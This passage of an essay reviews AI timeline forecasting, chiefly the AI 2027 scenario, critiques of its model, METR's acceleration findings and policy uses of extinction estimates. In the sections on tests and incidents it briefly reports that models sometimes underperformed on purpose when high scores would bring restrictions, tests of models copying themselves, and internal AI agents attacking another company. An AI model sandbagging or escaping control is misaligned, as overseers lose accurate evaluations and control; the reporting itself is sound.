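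*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI programs now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still have to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute already uses a group of AI models to estimate catastrophic risks. An excellent record on elections may not extend to these estimates, because neither the models nor human experts have any experience of human extinction. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives its experts' estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of extinction within a few decades at 25 per cent.

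A natural remedy would be to weight experts by their scores on test questions, as Cooke does, and the panel is collecting the scores needed for this. But so far neither the tournament nor the 2025 survey has shown that people who do better on near-term questions tend to share one view of the long-range future.

Waiting won't help much either. The tournament's superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62 per cent chance of surviving to 2100, and the AI experts gave it 97 per cent. The ratio of those probabilities is 1.03, so survival would reveal very little about which group was better informed. Like the reactor analysts, AI forecasters can ask about smaller events on the way to a catastrophe, such as a deployed system copying itself to outside computers without permission. They could then score those answers, but they would still need a well-supported account of how such events lead to extinction.

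## AI 2027, its models and its first scores

The best-known attempt to connect such smaller events to extinction is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. In late 2025 OpenBrain trains an AI model that is very good at helping with AI research and, as a side effect of learning to code, good at hacking. By March 2027 the company has AI programmers that outperform its best engineers. They speed up its research so much that superintelligent AI follows within the year. In one ending the race with competitors continues and AI kills everyone, and in the other a slowdown lets humanity survive.

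Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is a well-known blogger. Their team published the story with five research supplements and the code for a simulation. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The supplement on timelines matters most, because the rest of the story depends on the date it forecasts.

### From short tasks to a date

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wanted to predict the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, works through their simpler method:

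1. Take METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, at 80 per cent success. The simulation starts it at 15 minutes in 2025.
2. Decide what horizon a superhuman coder would have. Jurkovic said 1.5 months. Lifland made more allowance for the limits of METR's tests and said ten years.
3. Project the horizon forward until it reaches that threshold.
4. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap enough.
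5. Go through the whole period again day by day and let AI speed up the research. The first calendar day brings about 1.1 days' worth of progress, and later days bring more as the AI improves.

The program repeats this many times with randomly drawn inputs, which gives a spread of dates. Lifland preferred a longer version, in which the forecasters guess when AI will master RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, and project the horizon from there to a lower threshold. They then add their own estimates of the time needed to close several remaining gaps, such as coping with very large programs. Before accounting for any speed-up from AI, the horizon step takes about 18 months and the gaps another 24.

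The shape of the curve in step 3 has a large effect on the date. Let H₀ be the starting horizon and T₀ the time it takes to double. If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon after t months is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/T₀)

This grows fast, but it is finite at every date. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave this curve a probability of roughly 40 per cent. They gave about as much to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next three take 4.05, 3.65 and 3.28 months. The first n doublings together take

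T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. In the same way, somebody who walks a mile, then half a mile, then a quarter of a mile never gets past two miles. Infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. Solving for the horizon gives

H = H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The bracket reaches zero at 45 months. For a date in 2030 the formula returns a complex number.

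The table compares the two curves, counting 167 working hours to a month and leaving out steps 4 and 5.

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Doublings needed | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 | 45 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, but on the second curve it adds only eight months.

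### What titotal found

The last row of the table comes from an experiment that titotal reports. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the real program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which describes an AI that can do nothing. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because many runs used curves on which the starting point matters. Keepin had looked for energy forecasts that flipped after a small change to an input, but a forecast that stays the same after an absurd change is just as suspicious.

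METR's data did not require this curve, so Lifland and Jurkovic argued for it on other grounds. They noted that companies had begun to release models sooner after training. titotal answered that this counts against the curve. If companies held older models longer before release, more time passed between finishing the older and newer models than their release dates suggest, and progress was slower than it looked. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

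Lifland and Jurkovic also thought that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones. Lifland and Jurkovic further argued that a superhuman AI should have an infinite horizon, though they were not sure of this.

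Their best evidence was that METR had measured a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, compared with 7 months since 2019. The shorter estimate relied on a handful of models, and METR warned that a new kind of training might have given a one-time boost. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a better test, which compares how well different curves predict data they were not fitted to. Three of four measures, including the time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. But Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, so progress may have sped up once and then continued at a steady pace.

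titotal also ran step 5 backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools added between 3 and 30 per cent. This hindcast required no outside data, so the forecasters could have done it themselves. Because step 5 applies to every curve, even the one they called "exponential" grew faster than that.

The write-up did not always match the code. It described a fitted curve that predicted AI would master RE-Bench between early 2026 and early 2027, but the simulation never used this curve. Each forecaster entered his own range instead, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The team had also promoted a graph as AI 2027's prediction, although no version of the model had produced it. According to the graph's caption, each doubling gets 15 per cent easier, but the code used 10 per cent.

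### Lifland's reply

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted the criticism of the graph and of several unclear passages, and the team paid titotal a $500 bounty. He defended the rest, arguing that nobody has data on how AI will automate AI research, so a forecaster must either estimate the effect or leave out one of the most important factors.

Lifland also defended using judgement to override a fitted curve. When titotal fitted the RE-Bench scores without assuming a maximum, the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already reached. Lifland replied that this made no sense, because the reference solutions score 1 and better ones are possible. He was right, since AI systems reached 1.13 by the end of 2025.

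Lifland's case for the accelerating curve was strongest for very long tasks, because he thought going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks would probably be much easier than going from one day to ten days. This is a reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it gives little guidance about the next ten doublings, on which a date like 2027 depends. In a revised model from mid-2025, he let the acceleration begin late in some of the runs. Its median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, and it still gave a 25 to 40 per cent chance of one arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland wrote that even somebody who rejected any built-in acceleration should put the chance above 10 per cent if they accepted the rest of the model.

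Lifland called the model the "least bad" one available. Publishing it showed readers where the dates came from and gave others something to criticise and improve. Gordon and Helmer had also defended Delphi by comparing it with the alternatives. That defence justifies publishing a model, but the best of several poor models can still be too poor to plan by. titotal offered no rival model and advised people to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

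### Six curves, and what happened next

To show how little the data settled, titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's measurements, if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some of the measurements.

| Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with speed-ups from AI | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
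| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Progress speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's trend since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | never | never |

Later measurements have narrowed this down a little. The starting value of 15 minutes belongs to a model from February 2025. About 14 months later, Anthropic's Mythos preview reached 3.1 hours. For that date, METR's long-run trend gives one hour, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 2.2 hours, and the curve with shrinking doubling times gives 2.9 hours before any speed-up from AI. The comparison is rough because METR revised its set of tasks in between, but the long-run trend was clearly too slow. The other two forecasts are still too close to tell apart, as the two chromium forecasts were in their first decades.

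### Marks for the first year

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, they calculated how fast actual progress had been compared with progress in the scenario.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
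| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, they put progress at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They averaged by category, which was sensible because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75 per cent, and the median 84 per cent.

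The misdrawn graph made the forecast harder to score. Time horizons had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model's code that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. Anyone judging by the graph would therefore conclude that AI was well behind schedule, even though it was on time when compared with the code's output.

At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51. The explosive progress that the scenario places in 2027 would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the AI Futures Project changed this period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

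An average score does not show which predictions failed. The plot of AI 2027 depends on AI speeding up AI research, and this speed-up was far behind, at 17 per cent of the predicted level by one reading of the authors' own figures. A few months later, the authors sharply shortened their forecasts because of the same measure.

They judged most of their non-numerical predictions to be on pace. These judgments are weaker evidence, because they decided for themselves what counted as on pace, and they admitted that one long passage about training methods was already true when they published it.

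An independent tracker run from Hamburg follows 53 predictions from the story. In the spring of 2026 it rated 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as only "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. Counting the first three groups as successes, the success rate is 51 per cent of all predictions, 61 per cent without the untestable ones, and 87 per cent without the emerging ones as well. The tracker's founder noticed that risks were arriving before the general abilities expected to produce them. In particular, Mythos found thousands of serious software flaws about a year before a model in the story could have.

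The forecasting company FutureSearch had disagreed from the start. Its forecasters adapted the team's model and got a median of 2032, mainly because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. The team published this forecast beside its own. A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) called the parallels between the story and the news "scarily close" but moved the forecast only one year earlier, to 2031.

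Some of the parallels were also loose. In the story, the company sidelines individual employees who sympathise with AI safety, whereas the real US defence secretary declared the whole of Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a judge blocked the decision. FutureSearch admitted that a story is hard to score because nobody can count how many of its details were right.

### Later, then earlier

Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared. The forecasts moved later during 2025, and by January 2026 his median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The AI Futures Project had replaced the original models with a new one on 31 December 2025. The new model calculates how much "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) a company needs to reach a milestone. It still uses METR's time horizon to set that amount.

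In April 2026 both forecasters moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, and Kokotajlo's median became mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Time horizons were now doubling every four months instead of the 5.5 months they had assumed, and the latest coding agents had impressed them.

By August they trusted the time horizon less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon, if any, would let a company do without human programmers, and that people still disagreed about the shape of the curve. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. Doubling that gain three times brings it to 4, which makes them five times as fast.

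Good forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but swings of a year or more within a few months suggest that each median was much less certain than it looked. The milestone changed too, from the superhuman coder to an "Automated Coder" and then to a "Superhuman AI Researcher", so a reader can't plot all the dates as one series.

### The update of November 2026

The biggest change followed an investigation of Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

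Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

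Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of the story. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows development. They define this as the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They tried several methods, including these:

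| Method | Superhuman AI researcher by |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run their own model, but keep only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

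The methods draw on overlapping evidence, much of it from one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The last method also depends on a small share of the model's runs. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4 per cent chance by November, so Lifland and colleagues had to discard more than 96 per cent of those runs and base the forecast on the few that remained. If the model failed because its structure is wrong, the remaining runs are no better a guide than the others. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure and said they had reached no strong conclusion.

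The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks the finding matters more than a doubling suggests. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that progress comes from better software and more computing power, so if only software has sped up, it must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software advances require both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, software speeds up by the square root of the gain in labour, so AI must be making researchers four to nine times as productive. Because new ideas get harder to find, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, while Anthropic's staff informally report twelve.

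The squaring depends on giving labour and experiments equal weight. If labour's weight were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range would drop to between 2.7 and 4.8. The staff's reports support the higher figure, but people are unreliable judges of their own speed. An earlier METR experiment found that programmers took longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools.

The acceleration may also have another explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to coding agents. Anthropic's models showed no similar doubling in pace until late 2025. Each company's progress has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic's speedup may be a delayed effect of reasoning models.

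This fits the lower estimate for the industry as a whole and partly agrees with METR, which thought that other causes mattered more in late 2025. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are redacted, so outsiders can't weigh them. But a one-time boost should leave Anthropic at a steady, faster pace, while automated research should keep increasing its pace.

### The fall in pretraining loss

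*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) added more evidence on 22 November by publishing OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026, then about seven times as fast, at a rate of 0.156 a year. This means that the typical probability the models gave to the right text rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and at a rate of 17 per cent a year after it.

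This is a striking change, but the faster period had lasted only nine months and contains few models. The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a simple explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Delayed human work would produce the same speedup. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but anyone who credits AI with the speedup has to rule it out.

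Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite nearly three years of progress between them. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, which the loss doesn't cover. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

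Two indices of what models can do showed no such break. To explain the gap, METR researchers offered the hypothesis on 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until somebody tests it, the sevenfold figure is good evidence of faster pretraining at OpenAI but only weak evidence that AI's abilities as a whole are growing faster.

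Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) hopes companies can use such measures to decide when to slow down. If more companies published their curves, forecasters could check whether pretraining sped up everywhere or only where work had been delayed.

### Good habits and a misleading title

The *AI 2027* team has kept better records than most earlier futurists. It released its code, which let titotal show that the write-up and the simulation differed. It paid for criticism, offered prizes for rival scenarios and published FutureSearch's later date. It graded its first predictions after ten months and told readers how badly its model had missed the news of November. The 2025 curve was still unsound, and the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 wouldn't vindicate it, because the present forecast relies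 on other evidence.

The November forecast is also harder to check than the first one. Anyone could change a number in the original program, but METR based much of its judgement on redacted evidence that outsiders cannot see.

The title misled people more than anything else did. On the day of publication, Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 and that other team members' medians were later. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it "would be annoying". Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. The most likely year can still be improbable, much like Kahn's least surprising future.

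The website did not explain this prominently until November 2025. Meanwhile it carried the statement "our goal is predictive accuracy", so it was reasonable for readers to take the title as a prediction. Lifland also admitted that he had hesitated to add a warning about how many of the model's inputs were guesses, partly because it might make some readers dismiss the model as useless. He wondered whether this was motivated reasoning, and it probably was. Putting the median and a sentence about the guesses on the first page would have done the story little harm.

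The new forecast gives a clearer date but makes an exception for a "substantial" deliberate slowdown. Howerton and Lessler's advice to modellers applies here. If the forecasters specify now how long a pause would have to last, and at how many companies, to count as substantial, they won't have to decide at the end of 2027 whether they were wrong.

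## How AI forecasts reach governments and laboratories

Officials who talk about AI catastrophe have mostly cited a warning that contains no forecast. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many famous scientists and executives, asking leaders to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no date or probability. Within two weeks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed ways to govern AI worldwide and presented them as a response to the statement, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025). He spoke as if the experts agreed, although they were deeply divided. That September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the statement's words to the European Parliament, according to a review of the academic literature on AI and extinction (Bareis, Ackerl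 and Heil, 2026).

*AI 2027* also reached Vice President JD Vance, who told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked about a pause in AI development, he worried that China would not join one. Kokotajlo's team had written the story partly to show the dangers of a race, but a reader who believes it and distrusts China may conclude that America has to win. Fisher and Severini warn more generally that people who believe transformative AI is coming have a strong reason to try to build it first.

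Incidents seem to get a more practical response than forecasts do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Members of Congress then demanded urgent action, according to *AISN #79*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

### The case against extinction probabilities

Officials sometimes use numerical forecasts of AI risk. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15 per cent. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor use her remark as a cautionary example. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they don't mind researchers forecasting extinction among themselves, but they object when governments rely on the results,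 because a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, burdens the people who use them.

A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar cases, known as a reference class, as a car insurer does with past accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither is evidence about whether companies will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

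A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI forecasters have no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

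That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

People usually choose between such guesses by looking at the forecasters' records. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails for rare events. To show why, they imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster scores higher on the logarithmic score, a standard scoring rule. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of exaggerating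 small risks.

The number is so large because their two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in the outcomes outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the rare events, and about 100,000 questions are enough. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, about a thousand are enough, because the exaggerator expects ten of those events to happen and only about five do. A tournament could therefore detect this exaggeration by asking many questions about rare events. Its organisers would still have to assume that skill at forecasting, say, bank failures carries over to human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to question that assumption.

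They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They mention reasons the estimates might be too low, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

### Do decisions need a number?

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments can't avoid probabilities, because every decision implies one. Suppose a catastrophe would cost L, a new rule would cut its probability p by a fraction r, and the rule would cost c. The rule is worth having if

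p × r × L > c

Let L be $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, and let the rule cut the risk by a tenth.

| Cost of the rule | Worth it if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | 1% |
| $1 trillion | 10% |

The median superforecaster in the tournament gave a probability of 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. With the invented figures for the three rules, both would accept the cheapest rule, reject the most expensive and disagree only about the middle one. A rough probability can therefore be enough for some decisions.

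But the calculation only shows what a government must believe to reject a rule, and provides no evidence for that belief. The fraction r is at least as uncertain as p, and the surveys don't cover it. One of the essay's readers pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, whereas a typical estimate already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent the disaster. The result also depends on L. Anyone who counts all future generations as part of the loss can justify almost any cost at almost any probability, a line of reasoning that Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager.

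Another reply is that people who refuse to give numbers still have them in mind and hide them behind words such as "negligible". Khan's case supports this, because if she had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known that she put the chance of doom at 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor make a hidden estimate themselves when they write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk", meaning the risk of extinction. A reader objected that if the risk is so hard to estimate, they can't be confident about that either. They advise governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. That is a good objection. Still, a guess is no better founded when it is written as "5 per cent" instead of "unlikely", although it is clearer.

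In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests a compromise. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. One side in six is known to have a star, and he calls this proportion "belief". Up to four sides could have a star, so its "plausibility" is four in six. Someone who has to give a single probability might say one in three, but that number wouldn't show that three of the sides are unseen.

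An expert who puts the probability of extinction at 25 per cent may have a quarter of the evidence pointing towards it and three-quarters against. Or the expert may have 0.1 per cent for, 0.3 per cent against, and no idea about the other 99.6 per cent. An official should treat these two cases very differently, and can tell them apart by asking the expert how strong the evidence is on each side. The expert's answers would still be subjective, and an official who learns that almost everything is unknown still has to decide what to do.

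More data may not help much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny probability of extinction, but that the estimate would describe present systems, not the future ones people fear.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have also commissioned an assessment that mostly describes evidence instead of estimating the chance of doom. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, more than 30 people write it, and the UK AI Security Institute helps to run its secretariat.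 More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The published list of these nominators includes China but not the United States, where most leading laboratories are.

The writers have full discretion over the text, and these governments don't approve the summary line by line as governments do for the IPCC. The writers make no policy recommendations. Critics also take part, including Kapoor as a member of the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser. When experts disagree, the writers usually say so and explain what the disagreement is about. For example, they say experts disagree about jobs partly because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

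For AI progress up to 2030, they present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical parallel:

- Progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960.
- It slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did after the 1960s.
- It continues, as computer chips kept improving for five decades.
- It accelerates, as DNA sequencing did between 2000 and 2020.

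Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and give no probabilities. This avoids false precision but leaves officials to assign their own probabilities, as readers of the highest-emissions climate scenario did. The report does cite a pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI could soon advance as much in two years as it had in the previous six. The median probability was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters.

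The *International AI Safety Report* takes a long time to produce for such a fast-moving subject. It considered evidence published before December 2025 and reported that AI could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80 per cent success. If the long-run trend held, it projected, AI would handle projects of several hours by 2027 or 2028. METR's measurements passed three hours in May 2026, three months after the report came out. The report's team also issues shorter updates between editions, which helps. The United Nations now has its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its *Preliminary Report* in July.

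### Tests and if-then commitments

Governments can also test what a model can do now. The UK AI Security Institute has examined whether models could copy themselves to other computers, testing each step of the process separately. Bengio and colleagues report that two models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other steps. Other people can repeat such a test and argue about the result, though it gives no probability of catastrophe.

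The US government has used such tests to influence model releases. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because officials wanted time to assess its abilities. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their hacking abilities. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether its standards are sensible.

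Tests also have a problem that reactor engineers never faced, because some models can detect when they are being tested. In experiments, models sometimes scored lower than usual when they had information that high scores would lead to restrictions. A low score may therefore mean either that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that it has the ability but didn't show it.

Many companies connect such tests to "if-then" commitments. A company names in advance a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that ability would require. It then tests each new model. If the model has the ability, or the company can't rule it out, the safeguards must be in place before release. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 for this reason, and twelve companies published or updated their safety frameworks that year.

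An if-then commitment doesn't require agreement about when the dangerous ability will arrive, so people who expect it in 2027 and people who expect it in 2050 can both sign. But safeguards take time to build. If engineers need a year to build one and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, that length will have grown eightfold by the time they finish. Work on the safeguard therefore has to start before the test comes back positive, and the decision to start depends on a forecast.

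The companies also mostly set their own thresholds and judge their own results. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft, would have required safety testing, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the time would go into better security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also proposed laws that would let the government block models that reach dangerous abilities without matching safeguards, which would in effect make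 if-then commitments legally binding.

Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project added the pause to its model the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research would continue during the pause.

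These claims are about different things. A company that chooses to delay by six weeks may lose much of its lead over its rivals but hardly change when somebody builds dangerous AI.

Lifland also modelled "waiting periods", during which a company is not allowed to use a new model to improve later ones. Amodei had promised a 14-day period as an experiment and recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days.

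| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, and they come from a model that had just failed to predict METR's findings at Anthropic. As with reactor designs, the comparison between policies may be more reliable than the individual figures. Comparing policies is also a better use of a forecasting model than naming a year, because Lifland had to estimate what each policy would change, which extinction surveys leave out.

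He disagrees with Amodei about thresholds. He thinks that, given the state of risk assessment, officials deciding whether to block a model will inevitably face disputed judgement calls, and he would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

### Who profits and who pays

Anthropic made its stock market debut on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's announcement, having just raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. When a company warns about its own technology, it also tells investors how powerful that technology is, and strict rules may keep smaller competitors out. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some of the worried executives of wanting to shut out competitors. He invests in AI companies, so he also stands to gain from his position.

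These interests are a reason to check what each side says, but they don't show who is right. Amodei's delay at least required some sacrifice from the company, whereas a speech about extinction requires almost none. The harder problem is that laboratories hold much of the best evidence and can keep it secret, as Anthropic did with part of METR's findings.

Safety researchers have a different kind of conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded AI Impacts, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run it, later joined Anthropic, where his wife is president. Ajeya Cotra moved from the foundation to METR. Lifland was an informal reviewer of the *International AI Safety Report*. The community is so small that five reports that agree may represent far fewer than five independent opinions.

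The shared funding has not stopped unwelcome results. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, published the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk beside the experts' higher ones. But a government that wants an independent check should pay people outside this circle for one, as Bonn's research ministry did when it gave competing contracts to two institutes.

Some forecasters are now also advocates. The AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate with China. It is reasonable for people to act on forecasts they believe, but readers should ask whether these forecasters would publish a later date as readily as an earlier one. Their record is reassuring, since in 2025 they moved their forecasts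 to later dates.

### The charge of speculation

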